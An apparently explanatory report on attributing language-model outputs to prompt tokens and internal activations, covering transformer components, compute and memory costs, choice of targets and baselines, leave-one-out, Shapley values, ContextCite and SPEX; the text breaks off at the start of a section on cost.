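# Attributing a language model's output to its input tokens and internal activations, and what it costs

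## What is being attributed, and how cost is counted

Attribution in language models means scoring each part of a prompt, or each part of the model's internal computation, by how much it contributed to a chosen output. People use the scores to debug wrong answers, to look for biases in what a model relies on, and to find the few parts of a network with billions of parameters that are worth closer study. There is no single correct way to compute the scores. Methods differ in what they score, how they define contribution, and how much computation they need, so comparing them takes some knowledge of how a language model works and how much computation it takes to run one.

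### One prompt, two attributions

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, continues the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The number to explain, called the target, could be the score the model computes for "Austin" as the next word.

An input attribution divides credit for a prediction among the tokens in the prompt. If the prediction is "Austin", it might give +4 to "Dallas", +3 to "capital", +1 to "state" and about 0 to everything else (these numbers are invented). A negative score would mean that a token pushed the prediction away from "Austin". The scores show which tokens mattered, but not what the model did with them.

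A latent attribution instead scores activations, the numbers the model computes on the way from prompt to answer, each of which is called a latent. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found groups of learned features (patterns of internal activity that often match a recognisable concept), which they labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The word "Texas" isn't in the prompt, so no input attribution could have found it.

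They found these features in a substitute network trained to imitate part of the model, so they checked them in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they swapped the "Texas" features for "California" features from a parallel prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

### The parts of a transformer

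Claude and most other current language models are transformers. This report covers those that predict text from left to right. Such a model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The length of that vector, often several thousand entries, is the model's width, *d*.

The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers, which add to it without replacing it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give the now-standard description in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. In every layer, an attention block computes an update and adds it to the vector, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) does the same. The running total, called the residual stream, is the original embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. Attribution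 looks feasible because this sum is already divided into parts.

Attention blocks move information between positions. Each block contains several heads working in parallel, and at each position a head goes through four steps:

1. It computes a query vector from the stream at that position, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream there and at every earlier position.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the head's own width, which leaves one raw score per position.
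3. It applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights, all of them positive and together summing to 1.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products and maps the sum back to width *d*, ready for the residual stream.

A token can therefore affect a head's output in two ways. It can supply content through its value, or its key or query can change the attention weights, which determine how much of each token's content gets through. Researchers call the path through the values the OV circuit (output and value) and the path through the weights the QK circuit (query and key). In the Dallas prompt, the model makes its prediction from the stream at the last token, "is", and information from "Dallas" can reach that position only through attention.

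An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream's vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width *d*. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons' activations. Each activation sets how much of that neuron's fixed row in the second matrix the MLP adds to the stream.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the small language model Phi-1.5, which completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". Neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out for this prediction. It is most active on sentences about cold weather, and its row raises the scores of words such as "freezing" and "Arctic". Many recent models, including Llama and DeepSeek, use a gated MLP, which computes two versions of the first step and multiplies them entry by entry.

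Modern designs normalize the vector before each block, rescaling it to a standard size. The common version, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplies it by a learned constant. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Normalization complicates the sum, because the contribution a block receives from one earlier component now depends on the size of all the others. Ferrando and colleagues note that LayerNorm reduces to a matrix multiplication plus a constant if one treats the divisor as fixed, and many attribution methods treat it that way.

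After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the last divisor is held fixed, the logit for "Austin" is a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding of the last token. Each term includes only what its component adds directly, so a head that matters because a later MLP transforms its output may have a direct term close to zero.

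The gradient is the rate at which the target changes when one of the numbers it depends on changes slightly. For the function *f* = *x*² at *x* = 3, the gradient is 6, so raising *x* by 0.01 raises *f* by about 0.06. This estimate is accurate only for small changes. If *x* drops to 0, *f* falls by 9, whereas extrapolating from the gradient would give a fall of 18. Gradients are convenient to compute because applying the chain rule backwards from the output gives the gradient for every activation in the network in a single pass.

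### Forward passes, backward passes and memory

A forward pass runs the model from prompt to logits, and a backward pass computes gradients from a chosen output back to the prompt. Most comparisons of attribution methods measure compute in these two units, which a rule of thumb converts into floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single multiplications or additions. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on an open model for writing code, derives the rule. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* FLOPs per token. A backward pass takes about twice as many, or 4*N*. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the forward pass takes about 14 trillion FLOPs and the backward pass about 28 trillion.

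The figure for the backward pass comes from training, which needs gradients for both the weights and the activations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, counts 2*N* for each. Attribution does not need the weight gradients, so software that skips them should be able to run a backward pass with roughly the same compute as a forward pass. Even in training, the ratio of backward to forward compute is only approximately two. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives a range from 1:1 to 3:1, depending on the type of layer, the batch size and the depth of the network.

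In practice, the rule needs two corrections. Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only a few of their many MLPs, so *N* should count only the parameters in use. The rule also leaves out the work of comparing queries with keys and weighting the values, which grows with the length of the prompt. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the ratio of this work to the rest as *T*/8*d* for a prompt of *T* tokens, assuming typical model proportions. With a width *d* of 4,096, this work adds 3 per cent at 1,000 tokens and equals the rest at about 33,000. *CWM* counts only half of this work, because no token attends to later ones, so the two become equal at about 66,000 tokens.

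Memory has to be counted separately. A plain forward pass can discard most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again, so they must be stored. How To Scale Your Model counts about 20 stored vectors per token in each layer, at two bytes per number. For a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, a single prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 21 gigabytes, in addition to the weights. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only a fraction of the activations and recomputing the rest when the backward pass reaches them, which requires a second forward pass.

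### Baseline, completeness, faithfulness and coverage

Measuring what a word contributed means comparing the prompt with a version in which the word is missing. A neural network has no natural setting for "missing", so we substitute a value called the baseline. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, lists vectors of zeros, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as options, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. For example, "Dallas" might get one score when the baseline is a vector of zeros and another when it is the average of all embeddings.

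Completeness means that the scores add up to the target, or to the difference between the target and its value at the baseline. Suppose the logit for "Austin" is 12 on the full prompt and 4 on the baseline. The invented scores from earlier, 4, 3 and 1, satisfy completeness because they add up to the difference of 8. A score of 0.8 for each of ten tokens would too, so completeness cannot show that the total is divided correctly. Some methods keep the total constant at every layer as they work back through the network, and for those methods this property is called conservation.

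Faithfulness, the harder standard, is how well the scores match what happens to the target when the scored parts change. If "Dallas" has the highest score and "Fact" a score near zero, then replacing "Dallas" should lower the logit for "Austin" far more than replacing "Fact" does.

Coverage refers to the parts of the network that a method scores and the routes of influence that it follows. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a case where coverage was incomplete. Their model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but their method gave the word "National" almost no influence on the answer. The method holds all attention weights fixed at their observed values, so it traces the information that attention heads move between tokens but not why the heads move it. The researchers suspect that "National" affects the answer mainly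 by shaping those weights. If they are right, the near-zero score reflects a gap in the method, which a reader could not detect from the score alone.

### A toy model

A very small calculation is enough to show where the methods part ways. It has three inputs, one latent and one output:

| Quantity | Value | Stands for |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | an attention weight |
| x2 | 3 | the value it multiplies |
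| x3 | 1 | what the residual stream already holds |
| h = x1 · x2 | 6 | what the attention head adds |
| y = h + x3 | 7 | the target |

Real attention weights lie between 0 and 1, but this example uses whole numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The sum is easy to attribute, since 6 of the 7 comes from h and 1 comes from x3. The product is harder to attribute because 2 and 3 produced the 6 jointly and neither produced a share of it alone, so any division of the 6 between x1 and x2 depends on a convention. Every attention head and every gated MLP in a transformer contains such products.

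### One run per part, or one pass for everything

The direct way to find out what a part does is to change it and run the model again. This measures the exact effect of the change, but it takes one run for each part tested. The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens, so testing each of them takes only about ten runs. Testing internal activations takes far more. A model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 10,000 neurons per MLP has 1,024 heads and 320,000 neurons, and every neuron has a separate activation at every token position. Testing each neuron activation on a ten-token prompt would take 3.2 million forward passes. Ferrando and colleagues describe an automated search that tests the connections between components in this way, one run at a time, and judge it impractical for large models.

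By comparison, a gradient-based method estimates the effects of all those connections from two forward passes and one backward pass. It saves this much computation by using gradients, which describe the effects of small changes, to approximate the effects of large ones. Other fast methods hold the attention weights or normalization divisors fixed, or adopt a rule for dividing credit among the factors of a product. These shortcuts would cause no error in a network made only of additions and fixed multiplications, but a transformer's softmax, nonlinear MLP functions, normalization and products can make them inaccurate.

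Achtibat and colleagues claim to have overcome this, producing faithful scores for both inputs and latents with about as much computation as one backward pass. Measuring how much error a shortcut introduces in a real network requires running the slow tests on at least a sample of the parts.

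## Choosing the output, the comparison and the parts to score

An attribution method needs a number to explain, something to compare the prompt with, and a set of parts to score. Software often sets these by default. Changing any one of them can reorder the scores, even when the model, prompt and method stay the same.

### The target

The obvious target for the Dallas prompt is the logit for "Austin". Its drawback appears as soon as a second candidate comes in. Suppose that deleting a word from the prompt lowers the logits of three possible answers by these invented amounts:

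| Word deleted | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | "Houston" | "Austin" minus "Sacramento" | "Austin" minus "Houston" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| capital | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both "Dallas" and "capital" help to explain "Austin". But "capital" raises the scores of both capital cities equally, so it cannot explain why the model ranked "Austin" above "Sacramento". When the comparison is with "Houston", which is also in Texas but isn't its capital, "capital" gets all the credit.

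Yin and Neubig (2022) applied this idea to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary scores are usually highest for "from", which explains little more than the "-ing" ending. The important word is "dog" when "barking" is compared with "crying", and "stop" when it is compared with "walking".

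For many methods, including deletion, the contrastive score is one candidate's score minus the other's, as in the table. Subtraction fails for methods that use only the size of a gradient and not its sign, so those have to be applied to the logit difference itself.

To test the idea, Yin and Neubig used sentences in which a grammar rule identifies the word that should matter. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". On two old models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked the right word higher than ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. The benefit to human readers was small. Ten graduate students guessing which of two words GPT-2 had predicted were right 61.4 per cent of the time with no explanation, 64.0 per cent with one kind of gradient score and 65.6 per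 cent with its contrastive version.

The log-probability of "Austin" is also a contrast. It equals the logit for "Austin" minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits, so it compares "Austin" with the whole vocabulary and gives likely alternatives more weight than unlikely ones. An input word that raises every logit equally gets no credit. In a difference between two log-probabilities, the logarithm term cancels and leaves the logit difference.

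Probabilities and log-probabilities both saturate. If there are only two candidate tokens and their logits are equal, adding 2 to the logit for "Austin" raises its probability from 50 to 88 per cent and its log-probability by 0.57. If the logit for "Austin" is already 4 higher, the same addition raises its probability from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent and its log-probability by only 0.02. The logit difference rises by 2 in both cases.

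This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most when several measures disagree. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the same advice. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show that a poor target can hide relevant parts of the model. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had identified two attention heads that work against the correct name. On the same prompts, measuring the logit difference revealed both heads, but measuring the probability revealed only one.

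A change that damages the model indiscriminately can increase the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by lowering the wrong answer's logit, without raising the right answer's. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also looking at the two answers separately.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how much the target matters. It used 120 short questions and Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the real prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that two targets ranked the prompt's tokens identically. The correlation was 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability.

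Averaging gradients along the path explains the last figure, which is surprising because a higher probability always means a higher log-probability. At any one point, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so a single gradient would rank the tokens identically for both. But the probability changes along the path, so the two averages weight its points differently.

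A contrast also needs a sensible alternative, which real mistakes do not always have. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied wrong answers by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. They attributed the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a better one. They used four language models to propose where each answer first went wrong, and people checked the proposals that at least two models shared. An alternative token counted only if substituting it corrected the answer. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the better token's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

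These conditions left a usable pair for 41 per cent of the failures on the mathematics benchmark and only 17 to 21 per cent on the other three. Even a good pair may not explain a failure. One model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about "1.4", then continued with 0 when the next digit should have been 1. Tan and colleagues think that explaining this error may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

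### The comparison

Every score measures a difference from a baseline. In the toy model, the attention head adds h = 6 to the target. Setting h to zero lowers the target by 6. If the head adds 5 on an average prompt, replacing h with that average lowers the target by only 1. If h is 2 on some counterfactual prompt, using that value lowers the target by 4. All three results are exact, but each measures the head's effect relative to a different baseline.

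| Comparison | What the score measures | How a poor choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Everything the part adds, including what it adds on every prompt | The model breaks down, and parts unrelated to the task look important |
| Average activation | How far this prompt departs from the average | A part that does the same job on every prompt scores near zero |
| Mask token | The loss of a word whose position stays occupied | The output reflects the strange token more than the missing word |
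| Counterfactual prompt | The difference between two chosen prompts | A part that both prompts need scores near zero |

Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and real text may never produce it. If so, setting an activation to zero gives later layers an input unlike anything in training. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's contribution so as to exclude zeros and averages, reasoning that neither value ever occurs. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that grade text, recommends zeros only when no pair of prompts is available. Using a mask token for inputs raises a similar problem, since most left-to-right models are never trained on one.

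A counterfactual prompt keeps the model's input similar to its training text and lets the researcher choose what varies. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between the two prompts finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses those that make the answer a country, because they work the same way on both prompts. Likewise, changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" leaves "capital" without a score, even though the answer depends on it. A score near zero may therefore mean only that the token or component plays the same role in both prompts.

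Small differences between counterfactuals can change which components are picked up. For example, the answer to "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" is "Mary". Making Mary the giver changes the answer to "John" and moves it from the second name in the sentence to the first. Also reversing the opening to "Mary and John" keeps "John" as the answer but puts it back in second place. The first counterfactual therefore picks up components that track the name or its position, while the second picks up only those that track the name. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes like these for exploring a model, and a wide range of changes for confirming a finished explanation.

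Instead of writing a second prompt, some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in related words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they ran GPT-2 XL on the altered prompt and restored the original activations of five adjacent MLP layers at a time. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost vanished with swapped words. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

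Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text does not, though they do not call the noise results an illusion. One early head in GPT-2 small helps with the John and Mary task by detecting that a name has occurred twice. With noise, its normal attention pattern largely disappeared, and the head appeared harmful on two of the three measures. Noise can also be too weak. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that at a slightly lower noise level than the original experiments used, the model can still give the right answer. Both problems are reasons to run the comparison prompt by itself before computing any scores, to check whether the target changes and whether the output still looks normal.

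### The parts

The input can be divided into tokens, sentences or paragraphs for scoring. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines the task to allow any of these, across all or part of the input. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, scores the context for a generated answer at several levels of detail. Larger parts need fewer tests and are easier to read, but a sentence's score does not show which of its words mattered.

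For latents, the coarsest useful part is usually the residual stream at one layer and one position. The next finer parts are the outputs of whole MLPs and attention heads, followed by single neurons or learned features. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the stream and moving to smaller parts later. However, a coarse score can hide effects that cancel out. Tan and colleagues added up the scores of all the entries in each stream vector, so an entry that strongly favoured the wrong answer could offset one that strongly opposed it, leaving a total near zero.

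Choosing finer parts means scoring more of them. A configuration file in a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B on Hugging Face lists 32 layers, with 32 heads and 14,336 MLP neurons in each. That makes 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons at every token position. A 1,000-token prompt has 1,000 inputs to score, about a million head outputs and about 459 million neuron activations. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

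### How inputs differ from latents

Everything in the network that varies with the prompt starts from the prompt's tokens, and latents are later steps in the same computation. The residual stream after layer 10, taken at all positions, carries everything that later layers receive, so it can account for the whole target. The same is true of the residual stream after layer 11.

Adding scores from different layers therefore counts the same contributions more than once. In the toy model, the latent layer consists of h = 6 and x3 = 1, which account for all of y = 7. If a method divides the 6 equally between the inputs x1 and x2, the input scores are 3, 3 and 1, which also add up to 7. Adding the two sets gives 14, because it counts both the 6 that x1 and x2 contribute through h and the 1 from x3 twice. In a 32-layer model, the residual stream can be scored at 33 points, including the one before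 the first layer, so adding complete scores from all of them would count the target 33 times.

An incomplete cut produces the opposite error. Scoring h alone accounts for only 6 of the 7, since x3 reaches the output without passing through h. The neurons of any single MLP are also an incomplete cut, because the residual stream carries information past them.

Inputs are also easier to change realistically than latents. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" gives a sentence that someone might well write. A latent's new value must come from another run, an average or an arbitrary choice such as zero, while the rest of the activations still come from the original prompt. No text may be able to produce that combination.

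Anyone can read a token, but a high score for a head or a neuron does not show what that component does. Researchers have to work that out separately, and their interpretation may be wrong even if the score is accurate.

Scoring latents can show how competing influences develop. In one failure that Tan and colleagues examined, the prompt asked a model to repeat a request and then give two names in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request but then wrote "First" where the opening brackets should have come. The input scores identified which words favored each output but did not explain why the model chose "First". Scores for the residual stream showed that influence from the brackets rose sharply at layer 16 and exceeded that of "First", before large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 made "First" the stronger again.

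### Total and direct effects

Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit for "Austin", but a later MLP responds to the head by subtracting 1.8. The head's direct effect is 2, its indirect effect through the MLP is −1.8, and its total effect is the sum, 0.2. Changing the head and letting the rest of the network respond measures the total effect. Measuring the direct effect requires holding the outputs of later components at their values from before the change.

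Direct effects on a logit, unlike total effects, can be added across layers without double counting, because the logit is their sum once the final normalization divisor is fixed.

When direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in a fast estimate of either one can cause a large relative error in the total. If a method overestimates the indirect effect in the example by 10 per cent, it gets −1.98 instead of −1.8, and the total comes out as 0.02 instead of 0.2. Kramár and colleagues found this in practice. Two of the components that a gradient-based estimate wrongly ranked as unimportant had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects.

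Some heads also have backups that become active when the original fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so removing a head that directly adds 1 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3. The smaller figure correctly measures the effect of removing the head, but it understates what the head contributed before removal.

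A total effect can also leave it unclear how a component affects the output. A head might work entirely through a later component, or it might act directly while the later component amplifies its signal. Changing the head alone cannot distinguish these cases. Distinguishing them requires changing only the input that the later component receives from the head.

### When the model's own words are part of the input

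When a model writes more than one token, each token it generates becomes an input to the next step. Suppose someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers, "That state is Texas, and its capital is Austin." When we explain the word "Austin", the highest score may well go to "Texas", which the model itself wrote. This is a reasonable explanation of the last step, but a badly incomplete one of how the question led to the answer, because it leaves out why the model wrote "Texas".

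*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* calls this misreading the self-attribution fallacy. In its experiments, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the total attribution, ignoring signs, while the question received 25 per cent and the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the question) 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to formatting tokens, much of it to the contentless marker at the start of the text.

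One remedy is to keep the generated tokens fixed and score only the prompt. This removed the unwanted scores and also changed how the prompt tokens ranked. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and only a little over half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

However, keeping the generated tokens fixed can hide the influence the prompt has through them. With "Texas" already in place, "Dallas" might get almost no score for "Austin", even though the model would presumably have written "California" if the question had been about Oakland. To include this indirect influence, the target has to cover the whole answer, for example as the joint probability of all its tokens, and only the prompt can receive credit. Methods for long answers build on this idea.

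The paper proposes that every attribution should come with a "contract" that specifies five things:

- the score, such as a logit or a log-probability;
- the conditioning, meaning what stays fixed;
- the output to explain;
- the process by which the model generates text;
- the eligible features, meaning the parts that may receive credit.

Two common software tools, Inseq and Captum, typically explain the log-probability of one next token and also score earlier generated tokens. The ContextCite method explains the joint probability of an entire answer and scores only sources in the context, so its results can differ from theirs without either being wrong.

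Conditioning can also apply to a model's internal decisions. In a mixture of experts, a small change to the input can send a token to different MLPs, making the output jump in a way that gradients do not capture. The paper tested this on 60 questions with the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B. By completeness, Integrated Gradients scores should sum to the change in the target, apart from an error that shrinks as the method samples more points along its path. When the model chose its experts again at every point, the median gap between the sum and the change was 121 per cent of the change with 50 points and 47 per cent with 200. Keeping the original choice of experts reduced the gap to 37 and 17 per cent.

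The token rankings were still useful. Removing tokens in order of their scores did better than removing them in random orders for 91 per cent of the targets, and the size of the completeness gap was a poor predictor of which rankings would do well. All these results come from one attribution method and answers of at most 16 tokens, so the percentages may not hold for long answers, where the model's own words make up much more of the input.

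## Removing parts of the prompt and measuring the change

The simplest way to score part of a prompt is to delete it and run the model again. Suppose a prompt contains a question and twenty sentences of background, and we want to know which sentences the model's answer depends on. Leave-one-out works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record the target, such as the log-probability of the answer.
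2. Delete one sentence and run the model again, with the question and the answer unchanged.
3. Subtract the new value of the target from the original value. The difference is the sentence's score.
4. Restore the sentence and repeat the process with the next one.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, count *n* + 1 forward passes for *n* parts, so 20 sentences take 21 passes. A longer answer doesn't add passes, because the model can process the prompt and the finished answer together and compute the probability of every word in the answer at once. A sentence's score is the drop in the answer's natural-log probability when that sentence is deleted, so a score of 0.69 means the deletion halves the answer's probability.

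The scores can mislead when parts of the prompt work together or repeat each other.

### Interactions and Shapley values

In the toy model, y = x1 · x2 + x3 = 7. With zero as the baseline, removing either x1 or x2 lowers y to 1, so each scores 6. Removing x3 lowers y to 6, so x3 scores 1. These scores add up to 13, although y is only 7, because removing either x1 or x2 reduces the whole product to zero, so leave-one-out counts its 6 twice.

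An interaction is an effect that depends on a combination of parts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A review classifier labels this as positive, but masking "never" changes the label to negative. The positive label depends on "never" and "fails" appearing together. Methods that score words separately give positive credit to both, as though each word were positive on its own.

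Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide such joint effects among the parts. Imagine starting with an empty prompt and adding the parts one at a time, noting how much the target changes with each addition. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of parts, S is any set of parts that doesn't include part i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the target when only the parts in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The toy model has six orders:

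| Order of adding | Change from x1 | Change from x2 | Change from x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The averages add up to 7. Shapley values always satisfy completeness, because the changes in any one order add up to the difference between the model's output on the full prompt and its output on the empty one. The even split between x1 and x2 is natural, since neither has any effect without the other.

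The drawback is that an exact calculation must measure the target for every subset of the n parts, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes. That is 8 for the toy model and 1,024 for a prompt of ten tokens, but more than 10³⁰ for a prompt of a hundred sentences.

### Redundant parts

Leave-one-out can also give scores that are too low. Suppose two news articles in a prompt both report that a chief executive resigned on Tuesday, and the question is when she resigned. If we delete one article, the model can still find the day in the other. Each article therefore scores near zero, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

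If deleting two articles from the prompt lowers the target by 8, but deleting only one of them changes nothing, each article has a Shapley value of 4. Whichever article is added first raises the target by 8, and the second adds nothing. Each article comes first in half of the possible orders, so its average contribution is 4.

One extra forward pass, with all the parts removed, gives a rough check for dependence and redundancy among the parts. If the leave-one-out scores add up to much more than the total change in the target, some parts probably depend on each other. If they add up to much less, some are probably redundant. The check isn't conclusive, because the two effects can cancel out in the sum.

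A sentence that fully supports an answer can also get a low score because the model learned the same fact in training. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and distinguishes the sources that cause an answer, which removal finds, from those that support it, as a citation would. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer as a result, that sentence should score highly even though it doesn't support the answer.

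### Fitting a linear model to random removals

Running every combination of removals is impossible for long prompts, but a small random sample may be enough. The ContextCite method works like this:

1. Toss a coin for each sentence in the context, and delete the sentence if it comes up tails.
2. Run the model on what remains and record the probability *p* of the original answer. Convert it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit.
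3. Repeat with new coin tosses, for example 32 times in all.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted probability from which sentences were present. The coefficient of each sentence is its score.

In one example, the context had 98 sentences, so ContextCite had to estimate 98 coefficients from the results of 32 runs. Ordinary regression has no unique solution with so few results, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. This works if the answer depends on only a few sentences, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was often true. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the number of sentences in the context.

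LIME (2016) and KernelSHAP (2017) are older methods of the same kind. They differ from ContextCite mainly in how much weight the fit gives to each sampled prompt. LIME gives more weight to prompts that are closer to the original. KernelSHAP chooses the weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. For a prompt with *k* of its *d* parts present, the weight is

(*d* − 1) / [ C(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*) ]

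where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* parts from *d*. With ten parts, a prompt that lacks one of them gets 70 times the weight of a prompt that lacks five. The formula gives infinite weight to the full and empty prompts, which in practice means that the fit has to match both exactly. ContextCite gives all its samples equal weight.

Fitting a linear model to all eight combinations in the toy model, with equal weights and no LASSO penalty, gives scores of 3, 3 and 1. These match the Shapley values because the only interaction is between two parts. But a linear formula can't reproduce a product, so the fitted model is off by 1.5 on every combination. For the full input, it predicts 5.5 instead of 7.

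Heavy redundancy causes a bigger problem. Suppose ten sentences repeat the same fact, and removing all ten would lower the target by 8. Each sentence has a Shapley value of 0.8 but gets only about 0.02 in an equal-weight fit, because it matters only when the coin tosses have deleted the other nine. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to fail in such cases, and suggest checking the linear model's predictions on a few removals not used to fit it.

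The ContextCite paper tests its method with Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on news summaries and two sets of questions, using up to 1,000 examples of each. It measures how much the answer's log-probability falls after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predict the effects of random deletions. With 32 passes, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of text similarity. Leave-one-out needed about five times as many passes on one dataset, where the contexts averaged 166 sentences.

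ContextCite did better than KernelSHAP, especially with few samples. In another test, it gave the top score to a malicious instruction hidden in the context more than 95 per cent of the time, although at least two of the test sets had only about 20 prompts. When it scored single words instead of sentences, its scores predicted the effects of random deletions less well, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

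### Searching for interactions

SPEX handles such dependencies by scoring combinations of parts as well as single parts. It uses a Fourier transform over the presence or absence of parts to express the target as a sum of terms, each belonging to a set of parts. Removing one part flips the sign of every term whose set includes it.

In the toy model, adding one term for the pair x1 and x2 removes all the errors of the linear fit. The term is +1.5 when both are present or both are absent, and −1.5 when only one is present. Only five of the eight possible terms, including the constant, are nonzero.

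With 100 parts, there are about 79 million sets of five parts or fewer. SPEX relies on the terms for most of these sets being close to zero. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over noisy channels, to choose which parts to remove, so that the pattern of results identifies the few important sets. This still takes about 20,000 forward passes for 100 parts.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced that number about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a combination matters, the smaller combinations made by dropping one of its parts usually do too. This held more than 80 per cent of the time in a sample of film reviews and captioned images. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to predict the language model's output from which parts were randomly removed, then extracts the interactions from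 the trees.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on Llama-3.2-3B and DistilBERT, a small text classifier. After random removals from long inputs, SPEX predicted the models' outputs up to 20 per cent better than methods that don't model interactions. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, DistilBERT and a model that matches images with captions. It predicted their outputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than LASSO with the same number of passes, and it kept improving with more passes after LASSO had stopped.

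These tests use inputs with about half their parts missing, so some interactions may reflect how a model handles badly damaged text rather than how it processed the original. The results can also be hard to interpret. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that logical combinations of words don't correspond to anything in existing human annotations. One of SPEX's tests compared its combinations with sentences people had marked as necessary for an answer, but those annotations are plain lists and don't show which sentences have to be combined.

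### Fewer passes, and cheaper ones

The methods differ enormously in cost:

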